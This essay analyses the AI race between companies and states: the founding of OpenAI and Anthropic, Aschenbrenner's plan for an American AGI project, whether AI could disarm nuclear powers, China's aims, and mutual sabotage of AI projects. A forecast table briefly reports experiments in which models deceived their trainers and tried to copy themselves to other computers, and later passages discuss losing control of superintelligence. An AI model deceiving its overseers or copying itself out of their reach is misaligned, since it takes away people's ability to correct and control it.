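Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI much as OpenAI's founders had distrusted Google. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and five other employees and started Anthropic around the beginning of 2021. They left partly because they thought OpenAI was focusing too much on commercial products, according to Fortune. They also believed Altman took the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation less seriously than they did.

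Training frontier models is expensive, so Anthropic soon had to sell products and raise money from investors too. In early 2023 it was trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. In its pitch to investors, which TechCrunch obtained and AIwire (2023) quotes, Anthropic predicted that AI models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. It also believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

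Amadori and colleagues cite this sentence as an example of the belief in an insurmountable lead, which is part of the dominance doctrine. The sentence was also a sales argument, because an investor who believes that latecomers can never catch up has to invest now. The prediction refers to "companies" rather than a single winner, so it may have meant that a few leaders would shut out newcomers while still competing with each other.

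In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. No single company has left all the others behind, as Anthropic may have meant. Its prediction looks better so far if it meant that a small group would stay in front, although the Chinese developers are close enough to make "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" doubtful. The models that come after those of 2025 and 2026 will be a fairer test. Anthropic was right to bet that a company could join the leaders if it started early enough, but its rise from a small group of former OpenAI employees is evidence that a leading company's position is not secure.

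### Preventing a monopoly or speeding up the race

OpenAI's founders wanted no company to have a monopoly on advanced AI, and in 2026 none does. They can reasonably claim some of the credit. In 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, estimated that Google accounted for about a third of all AI research. It had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, while the top universities had each submitted 20 to 30. He saw no way for OpenAI to match Google's spending except by attaching itself to Tesla.

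But a monopoly was far from certain even without OpenAI. Facebook had thousands of processors of its own, and in 2017 China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Karpathy had warned that Google could quickly copy anything OpenAI published, but Google also published much of its own research, including the transformer, the design on which OpenAI built its language models.

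There is more direct evidence that the new companies sped up the race. Musk wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency", and in December 2016 he complained that making it a nonprofit had reduced that urgency. Disagreements about who could be trusted with AGI then led to more competitors. Musk turned to Tesla to build a counterweight to Google, and later founded xAI. In 2023 Sutskever helped remove Altman as chief executive, though Altman returned five days later. Sutskever then started Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product was safe superintelligence.

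The new companies may have both prevented a monopoly and shortened the time available for safety work. Losing some of that time may have been justified if the belief in a winner-takes-all race is true and Google could have used AGI to stop everyone else. Otherwise, the founders would have given up the time for unnecessary protection.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders also defend their work by arguing that, if AI is coming anyway, it is better to have a careful developer at the frontier than to leave the field to others. OpenAI's Charter argues that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough unless OpenAI also had leading AI systems, and the company has said that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. A leading company can also set an example and influence governments.

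This defence works only if the newcomer's greater care lowers the risk of disaster by more than competition raises it. Suppose, for illustration, that an existing developer would build AGI with a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and a more careful newcomer with a 10 per cent risk. If the newcomer has an even chance of finishing first and its arrival changes nothing else, the overall risk falls to 15 per cent. But if competition makes both cut their precautions, and each one's risk rises by more than five percentage points, the overall risk is higher than it would have been without the newcomer. If the newcomer has only a one-in-ten chance of winning, a rise of just over one point is enough to make the overall risk higher. In 2018 Musk thought the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small even with Tesla's money, but he wanted to try anyway.

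Critics reply that every developer can claim to be the careful one, and that competition makes careful developers act more like their rivals. Anthropic's founders made the second criticism of OpenAI. In 2018, Karpathy warned that a company too weak to compete seriously could make things worse by publishing research that stronger rivals can use.

OpenAI now responds to fears of monopoly mainly by promising everyone access to AI. In April 2026 Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution was for nobody to have the ring. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he did not call for many competing providers, so OpenAI could remain at the centre while describing its work as decentralisation. People who use an AI system through a company's website do not control it, because the company can change or withdraw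 it.

The defence would be stronger if a careful developer gave up something valuable that a less careful one would have kept. Amodei's 2026 call to slow AI development is some evidence for it, since such a call matters more from the head of a leading company than from an outsider. Stopping work to help a rival finish first, as OpenAI promised in 2018, would be much stronger evidence.

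## The 2024 plan for an American AGI project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligent AI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He argued that superintelligence would give its owners complete military dominance and that the United States had to build it before China. He also argued that no company should be trusted with AGI and that the government would have to run the work. Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports his account that OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 after he sent its board a memo about security.

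### From automated research to a decisive lead

The argument begins with AI that can do AI research. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner noted that better algorithms had been making AI about three times as efficient each year, a rate that would make it about 100,000 times as efficient in ten years. He expected the chips of 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, soon at ten times human speed or more. He thought these AI researchers could achieve the ten-year gain in a year or less, and compared it to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or from a preschooler to a smart high-school student.

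He admitted several things could slow this down. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and automated researchers would have no more of it than human ones. He therefore expected a million times more research effort to speed up progress only about tenfold. The last tenth of a researcher's job might also be hard to automate, which he thought would cause a delay of a couple of years. The best objection he had heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories if extra effort matters so much.

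At the old pace, a laboratory six months ahead has algorithms less than twice as efficient as its rival's. With a tenfold speed-up, if it starts an intelligence explosion six months before the rival does, its algorithms are about 300 times as efficient by the time the rival begins. Aschenbrenner therefore thought that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. But once the leader's progress slowed, a rival on the same path would catch up in about six months, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly.

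Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such an advantage could do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credited military technology that was 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He argued that if AI compressed a century of military research into less than a decade, a lead of two or three years would give a similar advantage.

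The Gulf War comparison works best for armies that already have their new weapons. The United States had spent years manufacturing its guided bombs and training people to use them, whereas a superintelligence would start with only designs. Aschenbrenner answered that robots would build the factories, and that superhuman hacking might be enough before then. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so his case depends heavily on the claim that superintelligence could defeat them too.

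### What the government would do

Aschenbrenner thought it an "insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. He compared it to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay private and work for the government, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He expected the intelligence explosion to follow in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

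He gave three main reasons for wanting the government in charge. He argued that only the state could protect the models from Chinese spies, who might otherwise steal a finished superintelligence. He also thought that a company's chief executive should not command the most powerful weapon in the world, and might even use it to overthrow the government. Finally, somebody would have to make wartime decisions, such as whether to delay a training run by three months for safety when intelligence agencies reported that China was catching up.

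Under the plan, democratic allies would join the project through a pact like the secret Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits.

Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about two years, partly for safety. He argued that a country that far ahead could stop for six months to make sure it controlled its AI, while one with a two-month lead could not risk stopping at all. In the 2013 race model, a bigger lead also lets the leader take more precautions.

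He dismissed a treaty as fanciful, by analogy with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the superpowers could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little. If no one had any warheads, a few hundred could let that country dominate everyone else. A country that secretly broke a pause on AGI could do the same if a few months' lead is decisive. The reasoning is sound, but it shares with the case for racing the premise that a short lead is decisive. If that premise is false, cheating matters less and a treaty becomes easier to keep.

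The plan also depends on China not attacking as it loses the race. Aschenbrenner expected countries that fell behind to have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters. But Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. They also point out that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States. Aschenbrenner recognized that danger and hoped the Constitution and the courts would contain it.

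### How the forecasts stand in 2026

Dubach's blog post compares the forecasts with events up to May 2026. Most of the technical forecasts had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones had not come true.

| Forecast in June 2024 | Situation in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models would improve greatly by thinking longer before answering | OpenAI released o1, which does this, later in 2024, and other companies followed |
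| AI would soon master GPQA, a test of graduate-level science | The best score had risen from about 60 to 94 per cent |
| Electricity would limit American data centres, and natural gas would power them | Gas projects had multiplied, and Meta had ordered ten gas plants for one site |
| The leading laboratories would merge into a government project by 2027 or 2028 | They were still competing |
| Congress would provide trillions of dollars | It had not, though private companies had announced a $500 billion investment plan called Stargate |
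| Democracies would form a coalition to build AGI | The United States was making separate deals with individual countries |
| Existing research would probably be enough to keep superintelligence under control | Experiments had found models deceiving their trainers and trying to copy themselves to other computers |

In August, Kannegieter (2024) complained that Aschenbrenner's essays rested their claim of imminent AGI on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Those assumptions have held up well so far. He was extending computing trends that had lasted for years, but he had no such trend for what governments would do.

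His deadline for the government project has not passed. He expected Washington to react as it did to Covid in 2020, when officials ignored the danger for weeks and then shut down the country and spent trillions. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses government laboratories to speed up science with AI. Trump's order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, but it left the leading AI companies independent.

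### How the idea spread

Before Aschenbrenner wrote, some officials in President Biden's administration thought that whichever country built AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, this belief was one reason the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in 2022.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals, an idea he credited to a draft from RAND. Transformer describes the rest of the plan as a carrot and a stick. Authoritarian countries could have the economic benefits of AI if they became liberal democracies. Otherwise, they would face a superior military equipped with AI.

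A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation closely resembles Aschenbrenner's plan, but similar ideas were common by then, so the commission may have got the idea elsewhere. The essays' language also appealed to some military writers. An article from the Marine Corps University, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" so that the "Free World" can win the AGI race and survive it.

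The Trump administration still described AI as a race, but one that America could win by gaining customers abroad, without necessarily reaching AGI first. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American technology. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, said that winning meant that the world would run on American technology rather than China's. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong".

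Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, returned to the idea of a lead. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States and its allies have tightened their controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, China is only a few months behind and puts AI to use faster, which strengthens its army, its hackers and its hold on its own people. Anthropic argues that a close race would also push companies to release models without enough testing, and that a large lead would give the United States more influence over how safely China develops AI. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

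### Staying ahead and stopping others

These proposals all put America first, but they differ in how they would treat other countries. Anthropic wants to slow China down and expects the contest to continue. It says the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Aschenbrenner wanted other countries to stop building superintelligence, under rules that the United States would enforce. Amodei's entente falls somewhere between the two, since it would use military superiority to win other countries over.

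A country can lose a lead and regain it, and it can benefit from one without coercing anybody. Stopping a rival requires power over that rival, and China and Russia have nuclear weapons. However, the same measures can serve both to gain a lead and to stop a rival. Anthropic hopes that an advantage in computing power will compound as AI does more of the research, and writes of the chance to "lock in" a lead. A Chinese official reading this could reasonably suspect that the lead is meant to be permanent. The fear that drives the security dilemma can therefore arise even if no one in Washington wants a monopoly.

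### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could probably destroy a country's nuclear deterrent before the country could use it. If he was wrong, the United States could not safely force China to give up its AI programme, no matter how large the American lead was.

Until 1945, a country generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. The economist Thomas Schelling saw that nuclear weapons had removed this requirement. Even a country that is losing a war can ruin the winner if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive any attack for it to strike back. James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population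 and a tiny economy, but its few nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade.

A disarming strike therefore has to be almost perfect. Suppose an attack destroys 95 per cent of a country's 600 warheads, leaving 30. If missile defences then stop nine out of ten of those, three still get through, and the attacker may lose three cities. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said that fear of retaliation has long kept countries from imposing their wishes on nuclear-armed rivals. They think a strike that was 95 per cent effective would not change this. In a summary of the interview, Rodriguez adds that nobody can test a first strike on its real target beforehand.

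Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. AI would have to combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor, track every missile submarine at once and guide weapons to all of them at nearly the same moment. If a country has ten at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is only about 60 per cent. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining the sensor data could be too hard for any computer, especially if the defender uses decoys. If submarines at sea did become easy to find, countries could move them to large inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy's submarine hunters could not follow. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

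**Mobile missiles** travel on trucks. AI could search satellite images for them much faster than people can, and Aschenbrenner imagined millions of mouse-sized drones creeping up on them. The defender can build dummy trucks, keep some bombers in the air and bury spare weapons. It can also choose each truck's route at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. But a drone already following a truck doesn't need to predict its route, so random routes help only if the defender can also find and destroy the drones.

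**Missile defence** would have to stop whatever survived. Aschenbrenner cited Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies shot down about 99 per cent of some 300 drones and missiles. If they had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1 per cent would have caused about three nuclear explosions. A defender also has to spend about $10 to counter each dollar an attacker spends on missiles. FAI's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s for the country that leads in AI. In the version published by AI Frontiers, that country's interceptors might cost $100,000 each while enemy missiles still cost $1 million.

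A tenfold fall in the defender's costs would only make the two sides' spending equal, but this would still be a serious change, because a much richer country could afford to match its enemy dollar for dollar. The country with the missiles would then have reason to avoid the defences, either by using hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably or by smuggling small bombs into the other country in advance. Fearon points out that traffickers get huge quantities of drugs past the police, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

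**Command networks** may be the weakest point. A bunker 700 metres underground protects leaders from most attacks, but it doesn't protect the digital links to their weapons. If a cyberattack cut those links, the surviving missiles might never receive an order to launch. Current AI capabilities support this part of Aschenbrenner's claim better than the others. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help.

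Nuclear forces can protect themselves by keeping critical systems off all outside networks and using paper code tables. Submarines and mobile launchers still need to receive radio signals, but Fearon expects good encryption could protect these. He also thinks disabled communications would probably recover, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government soon afterwards. A more dangerous option for a frightened government is to let local commanders or a machine launch the weapons if contact with the capital is lost. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and Rendall and colleagues think weaker states might find it attractive.

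### Who would adapt faster

Fearon concludes that what he calls the nuclear revolution would survive AGI. A disarming strike needs thousands of steps to go right the first time, and even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the strike's chances of success because nothing like it has ever happened. Few leaders would take that risk. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more danger. A country defending its own survival can outbid a much richer one, so a country whose economy AGI had made ten times larger still could not conquer a nuclear power.

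He accepts that AGI could bring large advantages in a conventional war, such as a fight over Taiwan, and that a sudden improvement in cyberattacks might leave a country exposed for a while. He worries more that AI will help terrorists and small groups obtain biological and chemical weapons. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people who control the weapons, though he thinks nuclear war might not be among our five biggest problems in that case.

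Others think AI would come too fast for these countermeasures. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI could make it practical to destroy nearly all of an enemy's silos, launchers and submarines. Pimpale also argues that a state able to do this to every other nuclear power without suffering unacceptable damage would have a decisive strategic advantage. FAI expects countries with weaker AI to struggle to rebuild their deterrents in time.

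Some countermeasures take only weeks, such as disconnecting a network, scattering launchers or sending more submarines to sea. China is already enlarging its arsenal, according to CNAS's *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025). New kinds of missiles and submarines take years, but the attacker also has to build sensors, drones and thousands of interceptors, which would be hard to hide from its rival. Fearon's case is therefore strong against a leader that is months ahead, but weaker against one that has been several years ahead and has robots to build its weapons, a much bigger lead than anyone has in 2026.

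Rendall and colleagues think Fearon dismisses superintelligence too easily, because a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. That is fair, but the leader ordering the strike would face the same uncertainty. She would have to trust an untested plan she could not fully understand, made by an AI she might not fully control.

Belief in a disarming strike could cause a war even if such a strike is impossible. In the same collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, so a government that wrongly feared for its deterrent might attack first. Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow one because governments would spend less time guessing what their rivals can do. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, argues, by contrast, that speed is dangerous because it makes companies and countries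 neglect safety and security.

Analysts have also begun to look beyond a single decisive blow. *Superpowers and AGI*, which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security in August 2026, offers a framework for the ways AGI could cause Washington or Beijing to gain or lose power and influence.

### Is China racing to AGI?

In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen if China's Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and thought Americans should plan for that. He did not say that China was already racing. Many people in Washington now speak as though the party has already woken up to AGI.

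Transformer reports that China's most detailed AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The state's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like the end point of a race.

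Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. But Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Several prominent ones think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world, so they see less reason to spend everything on larger language models.

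A secret Chinese AGI project would probably not appear in a Five-Year Plan, just as most of the American Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project. But a state effort to build AGI would need enormous computing power in one place, and Transformer finds no concerted move by Beijing to centralise it. Rendall and colleagues write that neither China nor the United States shows as much secrecy or control over technology as there was in the nuclear arms race. The American government has even allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

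Anthropic's paper gives the best evidence that China is racing. China has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Its armed forces hope AI will help them overtake America's, and they have used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories say they are short of chips and worry about falling further behind. This is strong evidence that China wants powerful AI, including for war, but much weaker evidence that its leaders think AI could give one country a decisive lead and are hurrying to get it. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes the two countries as pursuing "dramatically different strategies" for leadership in AI.

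Americans who believe that AGI will decide the future may be assuming that China's leaders believe it too, much as Arthur Compton assumed in 1942 that the Germans thought as he did. Even if this assumption is wrong now, China's leaders could change their minds later.

### Who promoted the story of a race

The AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story that China is racing to build superintelligence to gain lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors had a lot to gain from it. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government funding to compete. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

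Other companies used China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support each of its proposals, including looser copyright rules for training data.

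The story also helped sell AI to the armed forces. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, warned a congressional committee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essays. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and Transformer put the fund's assets at more than $1.5 billion.

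Companies that treat China as a rival do not always want the same policy. Anthropic has cited the danger from China in asking for tighter controls on chips, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling them. Aschenbrenner also seems an unlikely person to tell the story of a race with China only as a cover for profit. By his account, he gave up nearly $1 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 because he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

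The main critics are also not independent of each other, because Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Most of their evidence about lobbying comes from public advertisements, testimony and filings, which anyone can check. It shows that companies spread the story of a race with China and profited from it, but establishing whether China is racing requires evidence about what China does.

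Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

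## The doctrine of mutual sabotage

If China's leaders came to believe that American AI was about to give the United States lasting dominance, they might try to prevent it. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's Alexandr Wang based a strategy on this possibility. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that any great power would disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into a monopoly. The paper came out two months after Wang's newspaper advertisement about winning the AI war.

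The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering devastating retaliation. A government has two reasons to sabotage a rival that is close to superintelligence. The rival could use its AI to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of the AI, which could then threaten everyone, including the rival's allies. A government that expects sabotage should therefore see little point in trying for a monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the world is already approaching this standoff, but they also think keeping it stable will take care.

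"Superintelligence Strategy" identifies an "intelligence recursion" as the clearest sign of a bid for dominance. This is its term for the fully automated research that would drive an intelligence explosion.

### From spying to air strikes

The paper proposes a ladder of responses. A government would start with small, secret measures and move to larger, open ones only if the rival carried on.

Spying comes before sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax" and expect intelligence agencies to watch rival projects in any case. Stealing a model may even make sabotage unnecessary, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

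The next step is covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that engineers watch a model's performance closely during training. If they notice damage, they can go back to the last good copy of the model, so they lose only time.

An open cyberattack could destroy hardware. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, but it probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have. An attack on AI chips would have to work on different kinds of equipment at sites run by different organisations. Operators who noticed it could switch off the power.

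Missiles and drones could do more damage. Data centres for frontier AI are so large and produce so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Fences and cameras protect most data centres from intruders on the ground, but the cooling equipment stands in the open, and destroying some of it can shut down a whole site. In March 2026 Iran hit three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. These are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The strikes forced the sites offline and disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Iran also reportedly threatened to hit the Stargate AI data centre in the Emirates if the Americans bombed Iran's electricity grid (The Washington Times, 2026).

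The Iranian strikes are good evidence that data centres are fragile, but much weaker evidence that a government would bomb one to prevent AGI, because Iran was already at war and hit commercial sites outside the United States.

At the top of the ladder, a government would attack targets that have nothing to do with AI. Abecassis describes the lower steps as deterrence by denial, because they try to make the AI project fail. The top step is deterrence by punishment, which threatens a rival with so much harm elsewhere that even success would not be worth it. Punishment is more likely to lead to a general war, but Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on it, because delay alone will not deter a country that hopes to dominate the world.

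### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find all of them missing or doubtful for AI. Most of their doubts concern three conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A visible trigger | A missile attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming | Research improves by small steps, mostly out of sight |
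| A capable response | Enough weapons survive to devastate the attacker | Sabotage may only delay the project |
| A credible threat | A country under nuclear attack has little left to lose | The saboteur risks a war that it could have avoided |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAD is the wrong standard. MAD threatens revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM stops a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't require weapons that can survive a first strike or a victim that can't tell who sabotaged it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Their reply answers some of Wildeford and Delaney's seven points, but a government that wants to stop a project still has to notice it in time, have a way to stop it and be willing to take the risk.

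The hardest part of mutual sabotage may be noticing when a rival's progress calls for it. AI takes over research one task at a time, so a rival may never see a single step that seems worth a war. A model that a company trains to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will do, and they often find ways to improve it after training. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. Jason Ross Arnold warned in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a sudden jump in capability could catch governments off guard.

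In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They add that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has tested where that line is. But a vague line works best when crossing it is obvious, and a blackout is much easier to notice than AI taking over the research at an AI company.

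*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see these more easily, but such a rule would also delay many useful kinds of AI.

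Even a successful attack might not end a project. Companies can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites, and a determined government could put some of the work underground. Abecassis has watched players sabotage each other's projects in several exercises that simulate an AI race. The sabotage slowed both sides, but not even air strikes halted AI development in the exercises he had seen. Players in a game risk nothing real, so this is modest evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that protecting a project takes time and money that its owner would rather spend on research, so the threat of sabotage slows a race even when nobody carries it out.

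How much a delay achieves depends on what the saboteur wants. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If sabotage delayed the Americans by six months, they would lose their lead, and that might be enough for China to prevent a monopoly. But China could then be the one approaching superintelligence, and the Americans would have the same reason to sabotage it. A delay also does little for a government that fears an uncontrollable AI, unless someone uses the extra time to make AI safer.

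The threat of sabotage is hardest to believe when the target has nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings as proof that ambiguous threats work, but if those warnings deter attacks on America's power grid, they may also deter attacks on its data centres.

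*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), argues that MAIM could itself be very unstable. Each government would examine its rival's research "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and might attack too early because of poor intelligence. A later essay by Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that whoever reaches superintelligence before an attack could then prevent it. The threat of attack could therefore lead a developer to work faster, although it is meant to slow the developer down.

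Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They say governments will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so it is better to agree on warnings, steps and inspections beforehand. This is their best argument, and it supports talks and inspections more strongly than it supports their proposal that governments avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. A country that left its projects exposed would be relying on its rival to judge correctly when to attack them. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States would hide and harden its projects and threaten massive retaliation. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements.

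### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman also expect a bid for superintelligence to provoke attacks, but they conclude that governments should agree not to build it. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes, as the case for racing does, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. The paper does not defend either assumption, but argues that anyone who accepts both must also recognize three dangers.

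War between great powers is the first danger a racing country would face. If superintelligence could make a nuclear deterrent useless, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might judge a limited attack with conventional or cyber weapons less dangerous than waiting. The paper considers three reasons the rival might not attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The leader might hide its project, but satellites, electricity use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or the rival might expect to win, but only if the race was so close that neither side had time for safety.

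The reasoning is mostly sound, but a country that expects a rival to start racing later may hurry to finish first. This matters because the evidence that China's leaders are racing to AGI is weak. A rival that feels threatened also needs an attack that would work, so the objections to MAIM apply here too.

The leader also gains no lasting advantage if the rival's spies can steal its models. But security good enough to stop them gives the rival more reason to attack, and putting the whole project in a few secure places makes it an easier target.

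The paper takes no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, but argues that the danger is greater if superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage. If an AI could defeat the armies of great powers, losing control of it would be catastrophic. The claim that loss of control also becomes more likely needs another step. Katzke and Futerman argue that only very fast progress would give a decisive advantage, because slow progress would let others catch up or intervene. They add that fast progress leaves the least time to develop controls. That is plausible, but a country might also build up a decisive lead slowly if it could deny its rivals chips for years.

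The faster AI improves, the harder it is to control, but the less time a rival has to notice the progress and attack. A rival that expected very fast progress would have to attack early, perhaps while the data centres were still being built, when it would know least about what they were for.

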